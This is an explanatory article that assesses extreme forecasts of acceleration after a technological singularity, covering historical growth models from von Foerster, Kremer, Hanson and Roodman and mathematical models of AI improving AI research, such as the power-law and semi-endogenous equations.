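# Assessing extreme forecasts of technological acceleration after a singularity

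## What do forecasts of extreme progress after a singularity claim?

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which machines more capable than people drive progress so fast that earlier trends are no longer useful for predicting it. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when a few mathematicians asked where ever faster progress would lead, and what would happen if machines took over the design of better machines. Some singularity forecasts are that science will move a few times faster than it does today. The extreme ones are that industry will double in size every year or every few weeks, or that spacecraft will leave for other stars within years of the first AI systems that can do all human research.

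Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist, computer scientist and technology investor, made an extreme forecast in a July 2026 talk at the TEDxBoston conference. According to Recall's *The Next 10 Years of AI Will Change Everything* (2026), an automated summary of a video of the talk, he thinks that within five to ten years humanity may be able to make self-replicating probes that travel at close to the speed of light. These spacecraft could build copies of themselves from material at their destinations, so one launch could in principle put machines around every star in the galaxy. Wissner-Gross also argued that any aliens who know of Earth may have to make contact within the same period, out of self-preservation.

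The strength of the claim depends on its wording. Volný's *Každý den umírá 150 tisíc lidí. Superinteligence to může změnit*, a Czech news report of the talk, describes the ability to *design* such probes as drawing near, and applies the window of five to ten years instead to finding out whether humanity is alone in the universe. Neither account gives a launch date. Designing a probe is largely calculation, but building one takes factories and a great deal of energy, and a finished probe would still need years to reach even the nearest star.

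Wissner-Gross has set firmer dates for more immediate goals. In The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announce a plan to use "the Singularity" to solve humanity's problems within a decade. They schedule mathematics, code and physics for 2026 and 2027, chemistry and biology by 2031, and energy, climate and food by 2035. They treat the singularity as a tool, while Elon Musk treats it as something that has already happened. He wrote "Welcome to the Singularity" on 22 November 2026, after AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. These different meanings of the word need to be distinguished before anyone can assess the forecasts.

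### Meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite answer, as when one divides by zero. Astrophysicists use the word for a place where gravity is so strong that their equations fail in the same way. An essay in the newsletter Telling the Future compares the effect of superhuman intelligence on human lives to a black hole's warping of spacetime. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

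Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Extreme forecasts rely mostly on four of them.

The oldest of the four is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each better at building the next. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and the same argument applies to the machine it designs. The argument is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it doesn't specify how long each round takes or how much it improves the machines. It is as consistent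 with rounds that take twenty years and bring slight improvements as with rounds that take a week.

Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, focused less on the machines than on what forecasters could predict. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, whether through computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and thought that "our models must be discarded" at that point. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Sandberg calls this meaning of "singularity" the prediction horizon. Taken strictly, it undermines forecasts of probes or giant solar collectors, since those would come after the singularity. Vinge applied it a little less strictly. He thought that developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would likely come in the next century, but he admitted that he had only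 analogies for what would follow a month or two after the event.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as part of a long trend of accelerating change. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of evolution or technology supplies better methods for creating the next, so progress grows exponentially and the exponential growth rate also rises. Unlike Good's, his account has the acceleration beginning long before computers.

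The remaining claim is a mathematical blow-up, in which some measure of progress goes to infinity at a finite date. Sandberg calls this "infinite progress" and says that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that critics dismiss the whole subject because infinities are unphysical. The complaint is fair, because Good's loop could have enormous consequences even if it stopped after ten rounds.

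Some of the remaining meanings of "singularity" are nearly the opposite. In one, technology follows an S-shaped curve and the singularity is the midpoint, where progress stops accelerating and starts to slow. Sandberg describes D. J. LePoire's fit of such a curve to the history of physics, which puts the midpoint in 1925. Writers also disagree about whether a singularity happens to one machine or small group or to the whole economy, and whether it takes hours or centuries, so two people who both "expect the singularity" may agree on very little.

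### The vocabulary of growth

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent it doubles in 2.6 years, and at 100 percent in one year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth of three orders of magnitude is a thousandfold increase, which takes about ten doublings. It is easy to underestimate how much growth short doubling times produce. Something that doubles every four weeks doubles 13 times in a year and reaches 8,192 times its original size.

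The shape of growth matters as much as its starting speed. The table shows five hypothetical quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear | S-shaped, with a ceiling of 100 | Exponential | Super-exponential but always finite | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
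| 10 | 6 | 25 | 32 | about 2 billion | no value |
| 20 | 11 | 92 | 1,024 | a number of 308 digits | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays at two years. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then levels off under a ceiling. The S-shaped and exponential columns differ by no more than about one percent after four years but by more than tenfold after twenty, so a good exponential fit to early data does not show whether growth will level off.

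In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The column in the table has one doubling in the first two years, two in the next two, then four, then eight. Its values soon become absurdly large but remain finite. Singular growth is the special case in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The last column follows a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that AI systems do all the research needed to make computers faster, and that they run on those computers themselves. Each doubling of speed then halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The formula for the column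 is 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years. Its curve is a hyperbola, which is why this type of growth is called hyperbolic.

Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time needed to complete one round of a feedback loop, such as designing and training the next AI system. If one AI project doubles its output every one-month round and another quadruples its output every two-month round, both have a doubling time of one month, but their generation times are one month and two months. In Ord's analysis, whether growth can reach infinity depends on the generation time rather than the doubling time.

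### Four kinds of extreme claim

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), Cam Pedersen half-jokingly forecast **infinite progress** on a Tuesday in 2034. He fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on a standard test, the amount of text that a dollar buys from an AI model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Only the number of papers curved towards infinity at a finite date. Straight lines fitted the other four measures better, and when Pedersen fitted all five together, the best-fitting date was infinitely far away. He concluded that human attention was accelerating, and he interpreted the 2034 date as the point where the model breaks down.

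Serious modellers read such dates in the same way. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and even Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The models may still be useful, because a hyperbola could describe real progress well across several orders of magnitude before progress reaches some limit. A forecast of singular growth is therefore best read as a forecast of very fast growth with an unknown end.

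The best-known recent case that AI could speed up research many times over is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They ask the reader to imagine a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up. They think that AI able to substitute for human researchers would "probably" compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. That range is wide, since fitting thirty years of progress into three years is a speed-up by a factor of 10, and fitting it into three months is a factor of 120. Their claim is about knowledge and inventions, and does not by itself imply more steel, houses or power stations. They treat that possibility separately as an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories.

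**Physical output doubling in a year, weeks or days.** In the scenario *AI 2040*, a sequel to *AI 2027*, real gross domestic product (the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces) grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037. Five years at 100 percent would multiply output 32-fold. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports these figures. Its writer accepts that superintelligence could come soon but finds the scenario's economics absurd, including a fall in employment to 12 percent. The figures also describe just one imagined future, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

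Shorter doubling times come from narrower models. The economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence, in Sandberg's account, has doubling times of months. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks, according to *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Most examples of doubling in days come from biology, such as fruit fly populations. Epoch AI accepts the flies as proof that physical things can double that fast but considers them weak evidence about machines. These figures are not directly comparable, because a solar power system can double while the rest of the economy does not. Gross domestic product does not solve this problem, since Epoch AI notes that real growth on this measure could even fall during full automation, when machines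 can do every task needed for production, including making more machines.

**Expansion to other stars and galaxies.** Others besides Wissner-Gross have made forecasts of this kind. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, expects that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would "likely" develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to colonize the entire reachable universe.

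All three refer to having the technology or setting out, which is the only part that could happen quickly. Even ships that travel at nearly the speed of light and copy themselves at every stop would need about 150,000 years to fill the galaxy, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Smarter machines might let the ships leave sooner, but could hardly shorten the trip.

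### Three questions to ask of any such claim

A forecast like "we may have near-light-speed probes in ten years" combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether such probes are physically possible, how soon they could be built under stated assumptions, and how likely those assumptions are.

Physical possibility is the easiest to study, since known physics constrains it whatever anyone believes about AI. Armstrong and Sandberg took a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart, and checked the physics of each step. Such work can answer the objection that a technology is physically impossible, but a technology can be possible for a very long time before anyone builds it. Wissner-Gross limits another of his forecasts to inventions that the laws of physics permit. He expects people to understand nearly all such inventions from *Star Trek* in theory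 within ten years.

To forecast speed, Epoch AI proposes first defining the technology exactly, then specifying how many AI systems there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The last step is to estimate how much time or what resources these systems would need. Epoch AI's researchers could think of only one public example of such work, Binder's, which concerns solar power. Wissner-Gross may have done a calculation of this kind for his probes, but neither account of his talk contains one. Cotra's forecast of a year or two starts only once the vast population of superhuman agents exists, so it does not by itself give a calendar date.

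Forecasters who accept the same physics can disagree most about how likely the assumptions are, including whether AI systems will soon reach the required level and whether they will have the factories, energy and permission. Google DeepMind's paper *From AGI to ASI*, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, warns that progress far beyond human-level AI would not make a machine omnipotent or guarantee that it could build Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's light. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, asked about a related structure, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting a star. In late 2025 the 46 people who had answered gave it a 0.3 percent chance. The group is too small for its forecast to carry much weight. But the five years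 begin when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, so doubts about when that will happen cannot explain much of the low figure. Someone could also give that answer while accepting that a Dyson swarm is physically possible.

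## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity?

Over the past ten thousand years, the growth rates of the human population and economy have tended to rise as both became larger. This pattern is characteristic of hyperbolic growth rather than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to historical data and calculated when the curves would reach infinity. The most famous of these dates, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

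### A population formula with an end date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a difference between people and other animals. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk, cooperate and copy each other's solutions, so a larger population might support itself better and grow faster. The three researchers therefore made the growth rate rise with the population *N*, in proportion to *N* to the power 1/*k*. The solution of that equation is *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)ᵏ, which becomes infinite at the date *t*₀. They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

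*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹

where *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would have taken about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke.

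| Start of year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 231 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The estimate for year 1 comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, as cited in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012). The latest estimate comes from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

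The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for three decades after 1960, then fell below it around 1993. A reading list by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 item from *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall, whose recent essay is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), points out that the formula was more accurate than conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

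The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula required only 1.6 percent that year, but 2.9 percent in 1993 and 14 percent in 2020, by which time actual growth had fallen to about 1 percent. The population stayed above the curve for so long because it was already above it, and growing faster than the formula required, when the slowdown began. The formula therefore still looked accurate for some thirty years after growth began to slow, which is a reason for caution about any long-run curve supported only by its match with the totals.

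Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. But the 1960 paper urged them to do so. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to roughly halve the birth rate. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), today's global birth rate is slightly less than half that of 1960. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, 2026).

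Von Foerster and his colleagues also argued that the date their curve predicted had long been stable. They estimated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But according to Birchenall, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth of the Neolithic period would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

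### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a firmer economic basis. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, builds on Kremer's model and on earlier work by the demographer Ronald Lee.

In Kremer's mechanism, population growth and technological progress reinforce each other. A larger population contains more people who might invent something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Better technology produces more food. For most of history, the extra food allowed more children to survive rather than raising incomes, so the population grew and produced still more inventions.

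In the simplest version, each person has the same chance of improving technology, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the population *P*. If incomes stay near subsistence, the population can grow only as fast as technology allows, so its percentage growth rate is also proportional to *P*. This gives d*P*/d*t* = *cP*², where *c* is a constant. Suppose 10 million people take 1,000 years to double. The resulting 20 million have twice as many inventors and take only 500 years. The doubling times keep halving, as in Solomonoff's model of computer speed, so the population reaches infinity after 2,000 years. This is von Foerster's formula with *k* equal to 1.

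Kremer tested the idea on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. He found that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22, so doubling the population multiplied the growth rate by about 2.3, slightly more than in the simple version.

The mechanism does not by itself imply a singularity. Lee had used nearly the same ingredients in 1988, with people producing technology and technology supporting people, but he made the growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. His curves can therefore accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. A hyperbola also does not show that population was the cause. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) presents a model without population, in which new goods arise from combinations of existing ones. If no good ever disappears, the number of goods is certain to reach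 infinity in finite time. The model also produces a long flat stretch followed by a burst.

### Hanson's growth modes

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to similar data. He modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, or "growth modes", each of which dominated in turn. The hunting economy took roughly a quarter of a million years to double and the farming economy about nine hundred years, while the industrial economy doubles within years. Growth within a mode is steady, and the acceleration comes from the jumps between modes.

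Each jump made growth about a hundred times faster. The world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks. Hanson's own estimates led him to suggest a next growth mode in which the economy doubles in days.

That inference assumes that another growth mode is coming and that its jump will resemble the earlier ones. There have been only two such jumps, too few to predict the size of the next with much confidence. Hanson's pattern also doesn't require growth to become infinite. Roodman points out that a singularity would follow only from a cascade of further revolutions.

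### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman's model is the most careful attempt so far to fit a single accelerating process to the record. His preferred data start in 10,000 BCE, when he estimates world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, in 1990 dollars), and end in 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through such points. Roodman instead used a type of equation that financial analysts apply to prices that both drift and fluctuate randomly. In his model, the growth rate has a part that rises with the size of the economy, a constant part for decay, and a random part for shocks such as plagues. A shock that shrinks the economy has lasting effects, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. For each data point, the equation gives a range of likely values for the next one, and Roodman chose the constants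 that made the actual series most probable.

Roodman found that the growth rate rose with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raised it by about 46 percent. He then ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019. In the median run, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but the chance that a run never reaches it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

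Roodman does not believe in that infinity. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account, gives several reasons why the equation must fail at some point. The equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world at once. Real inventions take time to adopt, and any such delay prevents an infinite result. The equation also omits natural resources. When Roodman took a related model with several inputs and added resources that a growing economy depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and might "spike or plunge", and he considers AI the most likely cause of a spike.

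Roodman also tested how well the model predicted later output when fitted only to earlier data. If the model were right, actual output would be scattered at random between the high and low ends of its simulations. But when the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even with the earlier growth included in the fit. From 1990 on, output was low four times in a row.

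The three high values favour Hanson's view that industry was a real break. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) uses Maddison's data to reach the opposite conclusion, that population and output followed smooth hyperbolas and the Industrial Revolution did not alter them. A break of a few decades is easy to miss on a chart that covers two thousand years, so Roodman's point-by-point test is better evidence.

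### Kurzweil's milestones

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which says that each stage of evolution or technology speeds up the next, relies on a different kind of record, a timeline of major events from the origin of life to the computer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line, with the time between events shrinking towards the present.

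Charts of accelerating progress depend on someone's choice of events, and people know recent history in much finer detail. If an author always lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps shrink about tenfold at each step, and the chart shows acceleration towards the author's own lifetime. An author in 1500 with the same habit would have found a singularity around 1500. Kurzweil answered this kind of criticism by combining lists from many sources, which removes the quirks of any one author but not a bias that they all share.

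The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled similar milestone data, became one of Kurzweil's main critics. He argued that the milestones fit an S-shaped curve and that the pace of change is near its peak and will decline. The milestones cannot settle the disagreement because an S-shaped curve looks exponential early on.

Measurements of machine performance avoid the problem of choosing events. In *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) examined six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. All six improved faster than exponentially. More often than not, a hyperbola fitted them better than Kurzweil's double exponential (an exponential whose growth rate grows exponentially). This is stronger evidence for acceleration than any list of milestones, but only for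 information technology, because faster calculation does not imply that medicine or construction has accelerated at the same rate. Nagy and his colleagues take the blow-up date to mean that the trend has to change before then, and they mention the rising cost of chip factories as one thing that could end it sooner.

### How much can the data support?

Most of the acceleration in these curves took place before anyone counted people or output. Roodman and Kremer both use population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman also draws on a historical database whose population figures have a stated uncertainty of 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates differ by less than these margins, but largely because authors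 copied and adjusted each other's numbers.

Figures for ancient output are even weaker, because they are population multiplied by a guess at income per person. Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population between the dates for which Maddison estimated it. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Roodman also found what looks like a mistake in the figures for the more distant past. Hanson had used a 1984 estimate of half a million people for the period between one million and 500,000 years ago, but the area and density given in its source multiply to 9.65 million.

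Such errors may not matter much for the date. When Roodman lowered all his figures by their margin of error, with the oldest changing most, the median blow-up date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he raised them, it moved to 2043. This test covers only errors that all go in the same direction. His choice of data made a bigger difference. With figures back to a million years ago and annual data after 1950, the median was 2060, and keeping only one figure per decade after 1950 moved it to 2041.

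More data of the same kind could not make up for the shortage of independent cases. The record contains two great accelerations, the rise of farming and the rise of industry, in one connected world. Separate histories of Africa and of the Americas before European contact might have provided independent tests, but Roodman judged the available figures too sparse.

A good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because very different curves can pass through the same points. Hanson's exponentials, Kremer's hyperbola and Lee's curves, which always stay finite, all describe a long slow start and a steep recent rise. Even among hyperbolic curves, a good fit doesn't determine the date of the singularity precisely. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of von Foerster's formula, suggests moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17, which also gives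 a reasonably good match.

The slowdown since the 1960s is the most serious objection because it concerns the best data. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) finds that the growth of world output has been settling towards a constant 2.5 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. A smooth version of Roodman's curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019, but the actual average from 2000 to 2019 was 3.7 percent. If the curve keeps his exponent but starts in 2019 at 3.7 percent, it reaches infinity in about 2068. If it starts at 2.5 percent, it does so in about 2092.

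Roodman replies that history contains earlier slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation, and that nobody can be sure the current one is different. He also thinks economists have no simple explanation for steady growth. Their standard models produce it because they assume technology improves at a constant rate. When he let technology and every other input depend on output, steady growth almost never occurred. His argument puts the burden of explanation on those who expect 2.5 percent growth to continue, but it doesn't make the hyperbola's date more reliable.

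### Could AI restore the broken loop?

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. For most of the past 10,000 years, people could turn extra output into more of everything production needed, namely tools, knowledge and workers. Then richer societies began to have fewer children. Extra output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer led to more people, which broke Kremer's loop.

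Roodman points out a problem with explanations of this kind. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent a year. If the supply of people directly set the pace of invention, income growth should have slowed too. It may have held steady partly because a rising share of workers went into research and because American firms also use ideas from abroad, but both factors make growth depend less directly on births than it does in Kremer's model.

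If Davidson is broadly right, though, AI could restore the feedback loop. In *1960*, a blog essay on von Foerster's formula, Alexander (2019) describes AI as a possible way to convert money into researchers. A company can't use extra revenue to produce more adult scientists, but it could buy more computers and run more AI systems on them. Workers would then be a form of capital, and their number could again rise with output.

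Roodman gives an example of what would happen if every input could grow this way. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment in the next round is four times as large, so each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the round after that, output would rise 49-fold. This runaway growth need not occur if labour or technology grows only at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on investment.

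The reply supports the mechanism but not the predicted dates. Roodman's 2047 comes from extending a curve as if the loop had never broken, so it isn't evidence of when machines will be able to replace human workers. His exponent of 0.55 comes from a world in which a new worker took some twenty years to raise and train. An AI system can be copied in far less time, but it needs chips and electricity and may still depend on people for some tasks, and Maddison's tables have no data on any of these factors.

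## Can self-improving machines make progress infinite in a finite time?

Historical data cannot show how fast machines would improve other machines, so researchers model the feedback loop with equations. In the simplest equations, progress becomes infinite at a finite date if the returns to research are high enough. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, progress remains finite at every date, although growth can still be extremely fast.

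### The power-law equation

Let *A* be a measure of how capable AI systems are, and suppose that AI systems do the work of raising it. Most recent models use some version of the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *k* is a constant, and *r* determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of *A*. When *A* doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2ʳ, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase. Each doubling therefore takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before.

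| *r* | Speed after *A* doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth of *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | twice as long | linear |
| ½ | 1.4 times as fast | 41 percent longer | faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | twice as fast | the same | exponential |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times as fast | 7 percent shorter | infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | half as long | infinite at a finite date |

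If *r* is below 0, growth is slower than linear. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed a much stronger feedback, in which every fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Under this assumption, computing makes ordinary exponential progress if people do the research at a steady pace, but knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date if computers do it. According to Sandberg, Moravec soon thought the assumption far too optimistic and tried weaker ones.

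Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that any *r* above 1 makes *A* infinite in a finite time, but that this takes longer the closer *r* is to 1. If *A* starts growing at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, it becomes infinite after 1 year when *r* is 2, after 10 years when *r* is 1.1 and after 100 years when *r* is 1.01. In the last case, *A* is already about 10³⁰ times its starting value after 50 years.

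Real progress would not follow such a smooth curve, but becoming infinite in a finite time doesn't require one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if a quantity's growth rate never falls below a fixed multiple of the quantity raised to a power greater than 1, the quantity becomes infinite no later than it would by growing at exactly that minimum rate. Limits on electricity, memory or data transfer can rule this out by capping the growth rate.

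### Where the exponent comes from

Whether *r* exceeds 1 depends on whether the supply of research labour grows fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of research. Recent models take their account of this from the economist Charles Jones, whose "semi-endogenous" growth model of 1995 has the equation

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above 0 and represents how ideas become harder to find. The exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so with a constant number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially in practice because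 the population had too.

AI could change this by making *L* depend on *A*. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let *A* be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of computing power. If they have computing power *C*, the supply of research labour is *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

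With *C* fixed, this is the power-law equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, and *A* becomes infinite in a finite time if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, then *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before. If β is 1 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer.

Some researchers use *r* for the ratio λ/β. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this ratio to measure the returns to research. Its value differs from that of Ord's *r*, but the threshold is 1 for both.

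Current estimates of the ratio are too close to the threshold to settle the matter. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates it at 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. A ratio of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The central estimates the paper collects from earlier work range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

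Tadepalli also thinks one threshold is not enough. If only the total quantity of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. If AI becomes more efficient at those tasks but learns new ones too slowly, human researchers become the bottleneck. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers has to do more work.

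Acceleration can therefore be sustained only if both kinds of progress are fast enough. Tadepalli's central estimate for the second ratio, which concerns new tasks, is 3.45, but its range also extends below 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this share as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

His model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments and for training new systems. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. According to Tadepalli, its estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution.

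### Fast growth without an infinity

In Tadepalli's model, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the power-law form. He replaces *kA*ʳ with an arbitrary function *f*(*A*), which gives the speed of progress at each level of *A* and is always positive. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

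*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, *A* becomes infinite at time *t*\*. Growth is super-exponential under the weaker condition that *f*(*A*)/*A*, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit.

The function *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. If *A* starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the *n*th doubling takes roughly 1/*n* of a year. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. *A* grows double-exponentially and passes 10⁴⁴ within five years, but it is finite at every date. If *f*(*A*) is instead *A* (log *A*)², *A* becomes infinite after about 1.4 years.

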